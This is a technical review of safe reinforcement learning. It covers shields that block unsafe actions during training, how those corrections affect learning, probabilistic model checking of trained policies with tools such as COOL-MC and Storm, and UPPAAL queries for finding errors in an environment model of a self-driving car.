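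A shield can also make attempts last longer. In one of Carr's tasks, a robot crosses a maze of traps. A robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, but with a shield it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore finds some reward before it has learned anything, which matters most when rewards are rare.

But a shield can also slow learning or lower the agent's final reward. It may block actions in the best policy, as the water tank's shield does if the real inflow is weaker than the designer assumed. It also keeps the agent from seeing the consequences of bad choices. If the agent decides to turn in front of a nearby car and the shield makes it wait, the agent learns nothing about collisions.

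### The reward for a corrected action

In post-shielding, the action the agent chooses and the action that earns the reward can differ. Suppose the other car is near, the agent chooses to turn, and the shield makes it wait, which earns a reward of −1. The agent can record that reward for waiting. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for turning. The agent can record either a punishment set by the designer or the replacement action's reward of −1.

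With the second option, turning and waiting look equally good to the agent wherever the shield would replace one with the other. This does no harm while the shield is on. If somebody removes it and the agent picks at random between the two, it crashes with a probability of about 0.12, the same as an untrained car.

A punishment gives the agent a reason to avoid the unsafe action, but a punishment that is too small can backfire if it replaces the ordinary penalty for waiting. Suppose the agent loses 1 point when it chooses to wait, but only 0.5 points when it asks for a forbidden turn and is made to wait. It then does better by asking for the turn. Adding the punishment to the ordinary reward avoids this problem. Even then, the agent learns to avoid an unsafe action only where it has tried that action often enough, so the final policy can still include some unsafe choices.

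Pre-shielding avoids the question of credit because the agent chooses only from safe actions. But the agent still depends on the shield, because it never tries the forbidden actions and so cannot learn from experience to avoid them.

A third option is to treat the replacement as the agent's own choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of an agent that estimates how good actions are, learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), improve a policy using data that the same policy has produced, and a shield's replacement does not come from that policy. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig therefore write in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that these algorithms must store the proposed action.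 Off-policy algorithms can learn from other policies' data, so they can store either action.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues work with safety filters, which correct an unsafe command as little as possible, for instance by slightly reducing a drone's thrust. The punishment can then grow with the size of the correction, which makes it more informative. In their experiments, this gave better results than the other punishments they tried.

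*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways of assigning credit when an agent's action is replaced. Run-time assurance resembles post-shielding in that it replaces unsafe actions, but it usually relies on a backup controller or a set of safe states instead of a model checker. In almost all the experiments with PPO, agents that stored the replacement as their own choice failed to improve. In the simplest task, balancing a pendulum, these agents still needed about 28 corrections in 200 steps at the end of training, while PPO agents that stored their own proposals needed none. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, learned the pendulum task well either way.

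### Why learning can still converge

Researchers have proved that some learning algorithms converge to the best policy, given enough experience. These proofs assume that the environment is an MDP with fixed probabilities. A shield seems to break this assumption, because the agent's choices no longer have their usual effects.

Alshiekh and colleagues answer that the environment and the shield together form another MDP. In the left turn, turning and waiting have the same entries in this MDP until the other car has passed. Because the combination is still an MDP, any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one.

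The argument has two conditions. First, the agent must have access to the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, the shield's response depends on when the valve last changed, so an agent that observes only the water level would get different results from the same choice and be unable to tell why. The agent doesn't need this extra information for simple rules, such as never entering a certain square, if the environment's current state determines which actions are safe.

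The second condition is that the shield must not change over time. If it picks replacement actions at random, the probabilities must also stay the same.

Convergence alone does not guarantee a good result, because the agent might converge to the best policy under a very restrictive shield. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a stronger result for safety filters. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The agent then learns in an environment with

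P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r′(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

where P gives the original probabilities and r the original reward. A perfect filter turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. So whatever the agent proposes, a safe policy results, and the agent can still carry out any safe policy simply by proposing it. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore earns as much as the best safe policy in the original one.

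The theorem requires that training start in a safe state, that the filter never change and that it stay on after training. Oh and colleagues also tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks. They observed no violations during training, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of agents without a filter.

The theorem concerns the reward the agent eventually reaches, not how long it takes to get there. It does not cover a shield that blocks more than necessary because its abstraction is coarse, or a filter that is learned. According to *FAITH* (2026), a learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so a similar result gives no guarantee for the controller in use.

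Several of the shields in earlier sections change during training. Suppose a shield stops the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres and later, with better data, allows it. By then the agent has learned that choosing "open" at this level leaves the valve closed, which is no longer true. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield updated continuously from new data, and describes this setting as particularly challenging because safety and exploration can conflict.

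If the shield eventually stops changing, the convergence argument applies from then on. Another solution is to put everything that affects the shield's decisions into the state. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) adds the history of observation availability and the remaining safety budget to the state. The allowed actions can then change from step to step, but the rule that determines them stays the same.

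### Learning with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in four kinds of environment:

| Environment | Learning algorithm | Effect of the shield on learning |
|---|---|---|
| two grid worlds | Q-learning with a table | usually faster; final reward depended on how the agent received credit |
| car driving around a block | deep Q-network | faster, with no crashes |
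| *Seaquest* | deep Q-network | no change in performance |
| water tank | Q-learning and SARSA | same final policy, reached much sooner |

In the grid worlds, shielded agents tended to learn faster than unshielded ones, and only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. In both grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The smaller grid (9 × 9 squares) had bombs on which the robot could not stay for more than two steps. The larger grid (15 × 9 squares) had a second robot that circled the centre.

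However, the results depended on how the agent received credit. In the larger grid, the agent found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no punishment for corrections. Agents that submitted a single action or received punishments settled on a worse path. In the smaller grid, a shielded agent that submitted a ranking and received punishments reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not.

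When an agent proposes an unsafe action, it can update its estimates for both that action and the replacement. If it ranks three actions, it can update the estimates for up to four in one step. Some of the faster learning may therefore come from the extra updates and not from safer exploration.

In the driving task, the shield's only input was which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car improved but was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The shielded car learned faster without any punishment for corrections.

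In *Seaquest*, the shield kept the submarine within its rules but did not change the agent's performance, possibly because the rules cover only when to surface, while the game also involves shooting, dodging and collecting divers. Safer exploration therefore does not always speed up learning.

In the more recent *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer tested their automatically generated models on environments based on MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds. They trained PPO agents with and without pre-shielding and averaged the results over five runs.

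The first task was to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery squares, the agent had a 0.1 probability of sliding north or south, depending on the tilt. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer compared shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 to training without a shield. Both shielded agents earned a high reward early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

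In the second task, a shield that allowed no risk protected the agent from an adversary, and the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. Pranger and Könighofer explain that the shield lets the agent concentrate on the task.

These conditions favour the shield because its model matches the environment exactly, while the unshielded agent has to learn the same facts by trial and error. Post-shielding would also have been a harder test, since Pranger and Könighofer note that corrections can bias what the agent learns.

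Hamilton and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. When they tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning, in some comparisons the safe method had easier starting positions or more careful tuning. When they removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They do not name the studies, so their finding is not evidence against any particular result on shielding.

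### When the agent sees only part of the state

A robot with a limited field of view may not know exactly where it is, or where other robots are. The standard model for this is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state. The right action can then depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current observation.

Carr and colleagues built a shield for such agents. It keeps a list, called the belief support, of all states the environment could be in, and updates it after every action and observation. If a robot could be in any of three squares, an action counts as safe only if it is safe in all three. Calculating which actions are safe requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, because the shield allows no risk.

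Their shields also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it might never reach the goal. This requires a model with exactly the transitions that are possible in reality, because an extra transition could make a dead end look like a place with a way out. A model used only for safety may contain extra transitions, as the water tank's abstraction does. With dead ends blocked, an agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach the goal, though possibly after a very long time.

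Carr and colleagues tested five deep learning algorithms on six tasks with between 37 and 5,976 states. Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds. With REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from complete episodes, agents without a shield broke the safety rules in about 63% of episodes during training. Shielded agents never broke them, and they generally learned faster. In one task, the agent had to cross a grid while avoiding patrolling robots. Without the shield or the belief support, it learned to hide in a corner and earned an average reward of −100, while the best policy earned 991.

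A shield could help an agent learn in two ways, by providing information about the environment and by controlling which actions the agent can take. Carr and colleagues separated these effects by giving some unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. These agents learned faster than agents with only the observations, but the shield helped more. In the maze of traps, an unshielded agent that received the list of actions the shield would have allowed still did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the basic observations. The benefit therefore came largely from the experience the shield produced, not just from the information in its model.

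In a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, the shield helped much less, and training with it brought only a slight improvement. When moving at random, the agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, so rewards remained rare. The shield seldom restricted the agent, and the actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision.

In another task, a shield made the results worse when episodes were very short. A rover with uncertain movements had to reach a goal without running out of fuel. The shield made it turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel, so short episodes ended before it reached the goal. The unshielded rover often arrived within 13 steps, although it sometimes ran out of fuel. The difference disappeared with longer episodes, which gave the shielded rover enough attempts.

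### Removing the shield after training

A designer may want to remove a shield because it is too cautious or because the agent is easier to verify without it. Carr and colleagues compared two ways of removing it after 1,000 episodes of shielded training. They either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. With the gradual method, forbidden actions began to have their real consequences while the agent was still learning.

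The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was switched off suddenly, the agent still had about half as many violations as an agent that had never had a shield. The gradual method removed almost all of them, and the reward stayed close to that of an agent with a permanent shield. The method doesn't guarantee that there will be no violations, and Carr and colleagues suggest it for shields that are stricter than necessary, where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not critical.

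Hamilton and colleagues ran a larger study of dependence. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using ten random seeds for each configuration. They then tested every final policy 100 times with run-time assurance and 100 times without it. The table shows the success rates of PPO agents with one type of assurance, which simulates a backup controller to decide whether an action is safe.

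| Task | Punishment for corrections | Success with assurance on | Success with assurance off |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

They found that agents sometimes became dependent on the shield, and that this varied between agents that differed only in their random seed. Punishment made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

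An agent can also depend on assurance without this showing in its success rate. PPO agents were trained without punishment under another type of assurance, which uses a safe set defined in advance. They docked successfully in two dimensions 85% of the time with the assurance on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt, compared with about one step for agents that had been punished during training. The assurance had kept the unpunished agents within the limits during training, but they had not learned to stay within them on their own.

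Hamilton and colleagues judged the methods mainly by how well the agents performed without assurance. On that measure, agents trained without assurance but punished for actual violations were consistently among the best. Where training itself has to be safe, they recommend assurance with punishment. The other column of the table is more relevant to a designer who plans to leave the assurance on. It shows that punishment raised the success rate in three dimensions but lowered it in two dimensions.

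PPO benefited more from the assurance than SAC did. SAC is designed to try actions it has seldom taken, and the assurance kept it from exploring the unsafe ones. The comparison is not entirely fair because the docking rewards were designed with PPO in mind.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives more favourable results for a similar safety override. Removing the override worsened performance in all three control tasks tested. But the penalty for corrections was also removed in the same experiment, so the override alone may not explain the decline.

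Adding a shield to an agent trained without one can also cause chattering, which is jerky, inefficient movement that occurs when the agent keeps proposing an unsafe action and the shield keeps correcting it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues observed this on a small real drone. A PPO controller trained without the shield followed its planned path poorly once they switched the shield on, while one trained with the shield and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. This is a practical reason to train with a shield that will stay on in operation, even in a simulator where crashes do no damage.

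## What can model checking show about a trained policy?

Test runs like those of Hamilton and colleagues find frequent failures but can miss rare ones. With a model of the environment, a model checker can calculate the failure probability instead of estimating it from test runs.

The environment model may be too large for the model checker, as it often is for shields. But a trained policy takes only one action in each state and may visit only a small part of the environment.

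### Building only what the policy reaches

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that makes use of this. COOL-MC connects the model checker Storm to OpenAI Gym, a software platform for training agents. The user supplies an MDP, a trained policy and a property, and the tool builds the induced Markov chain as follows:

1. It starts in the initial state of the MDP.
2. It asks the policy which action it would take there.
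3. It adds every state to which this action can lead, with the probabilities from the MDP, and ignores all other actions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new states appear.
5. It passes the finished chain to Storm, which calculates the probability of the property.

The policy can be a neural network of any size, because the tool just queries it for actions and doesn't analyse its weights. However, the action must depend only on the current state, so the method doesn't cover policies with memory.

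How much this saves depends on the policy. In a taxi task with 8,576 states, the trained policy reached only 252. In another task, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full MDP had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop. The induced chain still had a million states but only 29 million transitions, and Storm calculated that the agent would take about 471 steps on average before a collision. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took less than four. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the induced chain was too large.

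### A chain worked out by hand

In a later paper on the same tool, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, gives an example model with four states. Suppose that it describes a robot that has to reach its charger before its battery is empty:

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| start | level route | corridor (0.7) or charger (0.3) |
| start | ramp | corridor (0.4) or empty battery (0.6) |
| corridor | drive on | charger (0.8) or empty battery (0.2) |

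Suppose the trained policy takes the ramp. COOL-MC adds the corridor and the empty battery to the chain, then asks for the action in the corridor and adds the charger. If x is the probability that the battery runs out, then

x(corridor) = 0.2

x(start) = 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.68

The level route would have a failure probability of only 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14, which is the best any policy can achieve. Most of the risk therefore comes from the policy rather than the task. If the minimum had been 0.6, further training could hardly have helped, and the designer would have needed a bigger battery or another route. But calculating the minimum requires the full MDP, which may be too large in the cases where COOL-MC is most useful.

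### Policies that choose at random

PPO and many other algorithms learn policies that give each action a probability. The first version of COOL-MC treated such a policy as if it always took its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead include every action that the policy might take. They then combine the policy's probabilities with those of the environment:

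P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all possible actions. If the robot takes the level route with probability 0.9 and the ramp with probability 0.1, it fails with probability 0.9 · 0.14 + 0.1 · 0.68 = 0.194. Checking only the most likely action would give 0.14.

The difference can be much larger. Gross and Spieker trained an agent on a simplified version of the game *Crazy Climber*, in which a player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects. The probability of ever being hit was 0 when the check included only the most likely actions, but 1 when it included all possible actions. It probably reached 1 because the query had no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step eventually leads to a collision. The more accurate check took about 22 minutes instead of two and a half,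 because the chain had five times as many states.

In the other two games tested, both methods gave the same results. If a developer switches off the random choice after training, the simpler check is the correct one because it describes the policy that will run.

### Ordering platelets for a blood bank

Gross's 2026 paper applies COOL-MC to a model of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Ordering too few platelets endangers patients, but ordering too many wastes donations because platelets keep for only about five days. The model records the day of the week, the stock in each of five age groups and the order that will arrive the next morning. On weekdays the agent can order up to 30 units, as long as there is room to store them. Demand is random and averages 8 units on Wednesdays and 1.75 on Saturdays. The penalty for a missing unit is five times the penalty for an expired one.

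Gross trained a PPO agent for 25,000 episodes and then checked it over 200 steps, which is 100 days because the model takes two steps per day:

| Property | Trained policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| the stock runs out | 0.029 | about 0.0000000003 |
| the store becomes full | 0.0105 | 0 |

The induced chain for the first property had 5,209 states, compared with about 1.7 million in the full MDP. Storm could still handle the full MDP in this case, which is how Gross obtained the last column.

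The trained policy's risk of running out is about 90 million times the minimum. This overstates how badly the agent learned, because it was trained to reduce a combined penalty for shortages and expired units, not the probability in the table. A single policy also may not achieve both minima. For example, an agent that never orders anything will never fill the store, but it won't minimize the risk of running out. Still, the comparison shows that most of the 2.9% risk is avoidable, which the agent's average reward would not have shown.

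In a more detailed query, the probability that the stock runs out without first dropping below five units was 0.015, about half the total probability of running out. Gross concludes that a human operator would get advance notice in the other half of cases. This may be too optimistic, because that half also includes runs in which the stock fell below five units, recovered, and then dropped to zero weeks later without a new warning.

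The same tool can test changes to a policy without retraining it. When Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, the risk of running out barely changed. Disconnecting the network's input for the freshest stock raised the risk more than elevenfold, while disconnecting the input for the pending order had no effect.

This kind of analysis can expose a policy that relies on the wrong information. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examined a sepsis treatment policy in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy based its decisions mainly on earlier doses, not on how the patient's condition was developing.

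### Policies written by language models

A language model can also act as the policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to describe each state in a prompt and turn the model's answer into an action. In the taxi task, for example, the prompt gives the taxi's position and remaining fuel. Fixed random seeds ensure the same prompt always produces the same answer.

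The result applies to the language model together with its prompt and the program that reads its answers, so changing the prompt's wording requires a new check. The language models generally did worse than policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. However, the language models were open ones small enough to run on a local computer in 2025, so this comparison is weak evidence about current models.

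Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used language models in a different way. They wrote the weights of a small neural network directly, as numbers, without any training. This is possible because a few neurons can express a simple rule. Many networks use the function relu(z) = max(0, z), and for whole numbers the expression

relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

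equals 1 if the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel and 0 otherwise. A language model can build a policy from such rules, but it can also make mistakes in the rules or the numbers.

Gross gave two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the PRISM code of the environment, the property and a short description. Each model had three runs on each of three tasks (a slippery frozen lake, a taxi and a simple stock market). All 18 networks reached the best possible probability before the language models received any feedback from Storm. That probability was 0.822 on the frozen lake and 1 in the other two tasks.

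Further checks revealed faults that did not show up in these results. All six taxi networks completed two jobs with certainty, but when Gross changed the task to three jobs, two of the networks never finished the third job. Checking the original property could not reveal this because its runs ended after the second job.

Gross also set a stricter safety requirement:

`P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]`

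`U` means "until". The formula requires that, with probability 1, the taxi completes two jobs and, until then, never carries a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. In each of six new runs, the language models eventually wrote a network that met this requirement.

One of these runs shows why a check of the whole policy is necessary. The first network met the requirement, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then corrected it using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share to 98.4%, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0. Wrong decisions matter only in states that the taxi visits, and a single one there can be enough to make it fail. Storm detected the failure, and the language model repaired the network in one round.

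All of these tasks were small enough for Storm to calculate the optimal actions itself, so solving them doesn't require a language model. The tasks are also public, and Gross notes that the language models may have seen them in training. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the value of the check than for this way of writing policies.

### Checking during training

If a finished policy fails its check, the developer may have to train it again without knowing whether the next version will pass. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, therefore made the check part of training. They worked with continuous systems, such as a car that has to gain momentum in a valley before it can climb a hill. Their method runs in a loop:

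1. The program divides the possible states into boxes. One box might contain all positions from 0 to 0.2 combined with all speeds from 0 to 0.02.
2. It trains a neural network that receives the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box.
3. For each box, it calculates the range of states that the chosen action can lead to, and adds a transition to every box that overlaps this range. From the box above, the car's next position is between 0 and 0.22, so the car may stay in the box or enter the next one.
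4. A model checker tests the properties on the resulting model. If they all hold, training ends.
5. Otherwise, the program splits the boxes in which a property fails and continues training with the smaller boxes.

This is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in model checking. To limit the number of boxes, the program splits them only along the variables that appear in the property. If the property is that the car eventually reaches the top, the program splits the positions into 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2 but does not split the speeds.

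Jin and colleagues tested the method on six control systems, including a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. They varied the properties and network sizes to make 16 cases, and the method produced a verified policy in all of them. For comparison, they trained networks in the usual way and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a tool for analysing neural controllers. It verified eight of the 16 cases, could not decide two, and did not support the properties in the other six. Simulations found violations in three of those eight unverified cases, but found none for the policies from the new method. The two training methods produced policies with similar rewards.

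Training on boxes also makes large networks easier to check, because the program needs only one action per box. When Jin and colleagues enlarged the car's network from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, the time needed to check whether the car reaches the top rose from 27 to 29 seconds. With Verisig, the time rose from 46 seconds to over an hour.

The method needs an exact description of how the system moves and assumes nothing happens at random. Some violations it finds are false alarms, because the boxes allow movements that the real system cannot make. The program splits the boxes anyway, which can add rounds of training. If no policy can satisfy the property, more rounds will not help.

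### Single decisions and whole runs

Many other tools check trained policies, but their guarantees differ. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, classify them partly by whether they are formal or probabilistic and whether they cover one decision or many:

| | One decision | A whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | proof that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden action | proof that no run in a model of the environment breaks a rule |
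| Probabilistic | estimate of how likely a forbidden action is within the range | estimate of how likely a run is to satisfy the rule, with a stated confidence |

"Probabilistic" means something different here than in "probabilistic model checking". COOL-MC's results are probabilities, but Storm calculates them from the complete chain, not from a sample, so COOL-MC is closer to the formal methods in this table.

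Checking single decisions doesn't require a model of the environment. In an example from the survey, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the tool checks that the robot never chooses to drive forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong. The robot could pass this check and still reach an unsafe state through a series of moves that each look harmless. Ruling that out requires checking whole runs, which takes a model and far more computation. Only three of the methods in the survey's main table cover more than one step, and Marzari and colleagues report that there are no standard benchmarks for such methods.

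Probabilistic methods can be much faster than exact ones. In one comparison, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all inputs for which an aircraft collision-avoidance network makes an unsafe choice. A probabilistic method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. This may be enough to show a developer where the network needs more training, but it does not prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

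### Repairs and model errors

A failed check does not make the policy safer. The robot's designer learns that the battery will run out in 68% of attempts, but still has to retrain the robot, replace its policy or add a shield. There is little evidence so far that a model checker's feedback can guide repairs by a language model. In Gross's 24 runs with written weights, the feedback led to a repaired network only once.

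A good result is also limited to the states in the induced chain. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of all states and still completed their two jobs with certainty. If a fault missing from the model put one of these taxis in an unexpected state, its next action could easily be wrong. An absolute shield, by contrast, lists safe actions for every state in the winning region, including states the agent has never visited.

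The calculation also depends on the environment model. According to Marzari and colleagues, most verification methods assume that the environment's behaviour is known or closely approximated. COOL-MC lets users train a policy in one environment and check it in a separate model, but Gross and colleagues do not require any formal relation between the two. If the training environment and the model differ, the result applies only to the model.

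The platelet study shows how much a small simplification can matter. Gross left out all days with a demand of more than 20 units. Without this cut-off, the same formula would predict such demand on about 1 in 10,000 Wednesdays. That is far more likely than the minimum risk of running out of stock, which Storm calculated as about 3 in 10 billion. The minimum is correct for the model, but a real blood bank could not rely on it.

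## What errors in the environment model can be found before training?

Shields and checks of finished policies both assume the environment model is correct, so neither can reveal a mistake in it. A designer can find some mistakes before training by examining the model itself. Gu proposes four queries for doing this and applies them to a self-driving car that has to turn left at an intersection. The example in the first section is a simplified version of this scenario.

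### A continuous car with a digital controller

The queries run on an earlier tool, *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which connects UPPAAL to CommonRoad, an open-source toolset for autonomous driving. CommonRoad offers almost 4,000 scenarios taken from real traffic. CommonUppRoad translates a scenario into a game between the car, which chooses its own actions, and its surroundings. Roads and parked vehicles become constants, so they don't add to the number of states.

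Two functions test for accidents. `offroad()` calculates where the car's corners are and tests whether they lie within the lanes. `collide()` covers each vehicle with circles and compares the shortest distance between the circles' centres with a fixed limit.

In the first version, the car could turn at only two speeds. Gu's later version allows much finer actions and separates the physical car from its controller:

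- The physical car moves continuously. Differential equations describe how its position, speed, acceleration and heading change.
- The controller works at fixed intervals. It reads the sensors once per sensing period and chooses an action once per decision period, which can be longer.
- The controller stores real numbers as integers. With four decimal places, it stores 2.12 as 21200. With one decimal place, it stores 21, which stands for 2.1.

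The model includes the integers because, according to the UPPAAL manual, exhaustive checks allow floating-point numbers and continuously changing quantities only if they don't affect which transitions are possible. Gu's exhaustive queries therefore use the stored integers, which change only when the controller reads its sensors. A proof from these queries covers the journey as the controller records it, which may differ from the physical journey.

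### A collision between two readings

Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 10 metres ahead, and a distance of less than 2 metres counts as a collision. The controller reads its sensors every two seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Distance to the obstacle (metres) | Does the controller take a reading? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | yes |
| 0.8 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 1.2 | 2 | no |
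| 2 | 10 | yes |

The car drives straight through the obstacle, but the measured distance is 10 metres at both readings. The collision lasts from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, so a sensing period of less than 0.4 seconds would have detected it. If the obstacle were another car approaching at the same speed, the collision would last only 0.2 seconds. A car that only grazes the edge of the 2-metre zone spends even less time inside it, so a short sensing period alone doesn't detect every collision.

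A safety margin solves this problem. If two readings a time h apart give distances d₁ and d₂, and the distance changes by at most v metres per second, then between the readings it cannot fall below

(d₁ + d₂ − v · h) / 2

In the example, this gives (10 + 10 − 10 · 2) / 2 = 0, which matches what happened. To rule out hidden collisions, the designer can require every reading to exceed the collision distance by v · h / 2. This margin is 10 metres for readings every two seconds and half a metre for readings every tenth of a second.

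Rounding can cause a different error. In Gu's model, the controller calculates each new position from the last stored values instead of measuring it, then stores the rounded result. Suppose the car moves at 0.4 metres per second and the controller updates its position every tenth of a second. Each update adds 0.04 metres, but rounding to one decimal place restores the old value, so the stored position never changes. After 20 seconds the car has moved 8 metres, but its stored position is still the starting point. A real position sensor would correct such an error at the next measurement, so the model may exaggerate this kind of drift.

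The calculation is also approximate, because it divides each sensing period into steps. A car that accelerates from rest at 1 metre per second squared covers 2 metres in two seconds. Gu's procedure gives 3 metres with two steps and 2.1 metres with 20.

### Is the stored information accurate enough?

The first query estimates how likely such errors are. In the notation of the UPPAAL manual, it is

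`Pr[<=MAXT](<> fabs(cv - i2d(iv)) > THD)`

Here `cv` is a physical quantity, such as the distance to the other car, and `iv` is the integer that the controller stores for it. The function `i2d` turns the integer back into a decimal number, and `fabs` takes the absolute value of the difference. The result is the probability that the two values differ by more than the threshold `THD` at some moment before the time limit `MAXT`.

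In the collision example, the stored distance stays at 10 metres until the second reading, while the true distance falls to zero. Any threshold below 10 metres would reveal the error, but the threshold must also allow for the normal delay between readings. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves one metre between readings a tenth of a second apart, so a threshold of half a metre would mark almost every run as faulty.

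This is the only one of the four queries that uses statistical model checking. UPPAAL simulates the car with randomly chosen actions, so the result is an estimate for random driving. The simulations could miss an error that arises only after an unusual sequence of actions.

If the probability is too high, Gu considers the other three queries pointless, because a path that is safe according to the stored values may not be safe on the road. The designer must first shorten the sensing period or store more decimal places.

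### Is there a safe path?

The second query is

`E[] !collide() && !offroad()`

A check before training can test whether the environment model has at least one path on which the car never collides and never leaves the road. If the check fails, every path in the model ends in an accident, and training cannot produce a safe policy. This would happen if the car started 5 metres from a wall at a speed from which it needs 10 metres to stop.

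If the check fails because there is no safe path, there can be no shield either. A car following a shield would stay safe however the other cars behaved within the model, so any one of those behaviours would produce a safe path.

The designer learns much less if the query succeeds, since a car that starts at rest and never moves may satisfy it. A fault in the model can also make the query succeed, because the definition in the UPPAAL manual allows a path to end in a state from which no transition is possible. If a programming error stops the whole model after the first step, that single step counts as a complete safe path. The designer can rule out such states with the separate query `A[] !deadlock`, provided the model isn't meant to stop at the time limit.

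### Is there a safe path to the goal?

A car that waits forever is safe but useless, so the third query adds the destination:

`E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()`

Gu describes this query as a test for a path that reaches the goal safely. As printed, however, it checks only the last state of the path, like the `E<>` queries in the first section, and `collide()` is false again once the car has moved away from the obstacle. The query therefore establishes a safe path only if the model records earlier collisions or prevents the car from driving on after one.

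Suppose a parked truck blocks the side road, so the car can't complete the turn. The query should find this kind of fault. The second query still holds because the car can wait at the line. If the model lets the car drive through the truck and continue, the third query holds as well. The fourth, which concerns only safety, also holds. All four queries can therefore give a positive result even though the task is impossible.

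The correction is simple. The designer adds a variable `crashed` to the model, which becomes true at the first collision or departure from the road and then stays true. The query becomes

`E<> goal() && !crashed`

UPPAAL doesn't allow a query to change the state, so the function `collide()` can't record a collision when a query calls it. The variable therefore has to be part of the model. A version of UPPAAL for games with several players has an alternative, the operator `U` ("until"), which can express that a path remains safe until it reaches the goal.

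Even the corrected query covers only collisions that show up in the controller's readings. If the car can pass through the truck between two readings, `crashed` stays false. This is one reason to run the first query beforehand.

### One lucky path or a safe strategy?

The fourth query is the one that computes a shield:

`strategy safe = control: A[] !collide() && !offroad()`

The first query succeeds if the car can stay safe whatever the other cars do. The second succeeds if at least one combination of the car's actions and the other cars' actions is safe, which in effect allows the other cars to cooperate.

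Suppose the car follows another at 10 metres per second with a gap of 8 metres. The car in front may brake at any time, and both cars brake equally hard. The following car makes its first decision after one second. If the car in front doesn't brake, there is no accident, so the second query holds. But if it brakes immediately, the following car travels 10 metres before it can react. The gap is 2 metres too short, so no strategy is safe and the fourth query fails.

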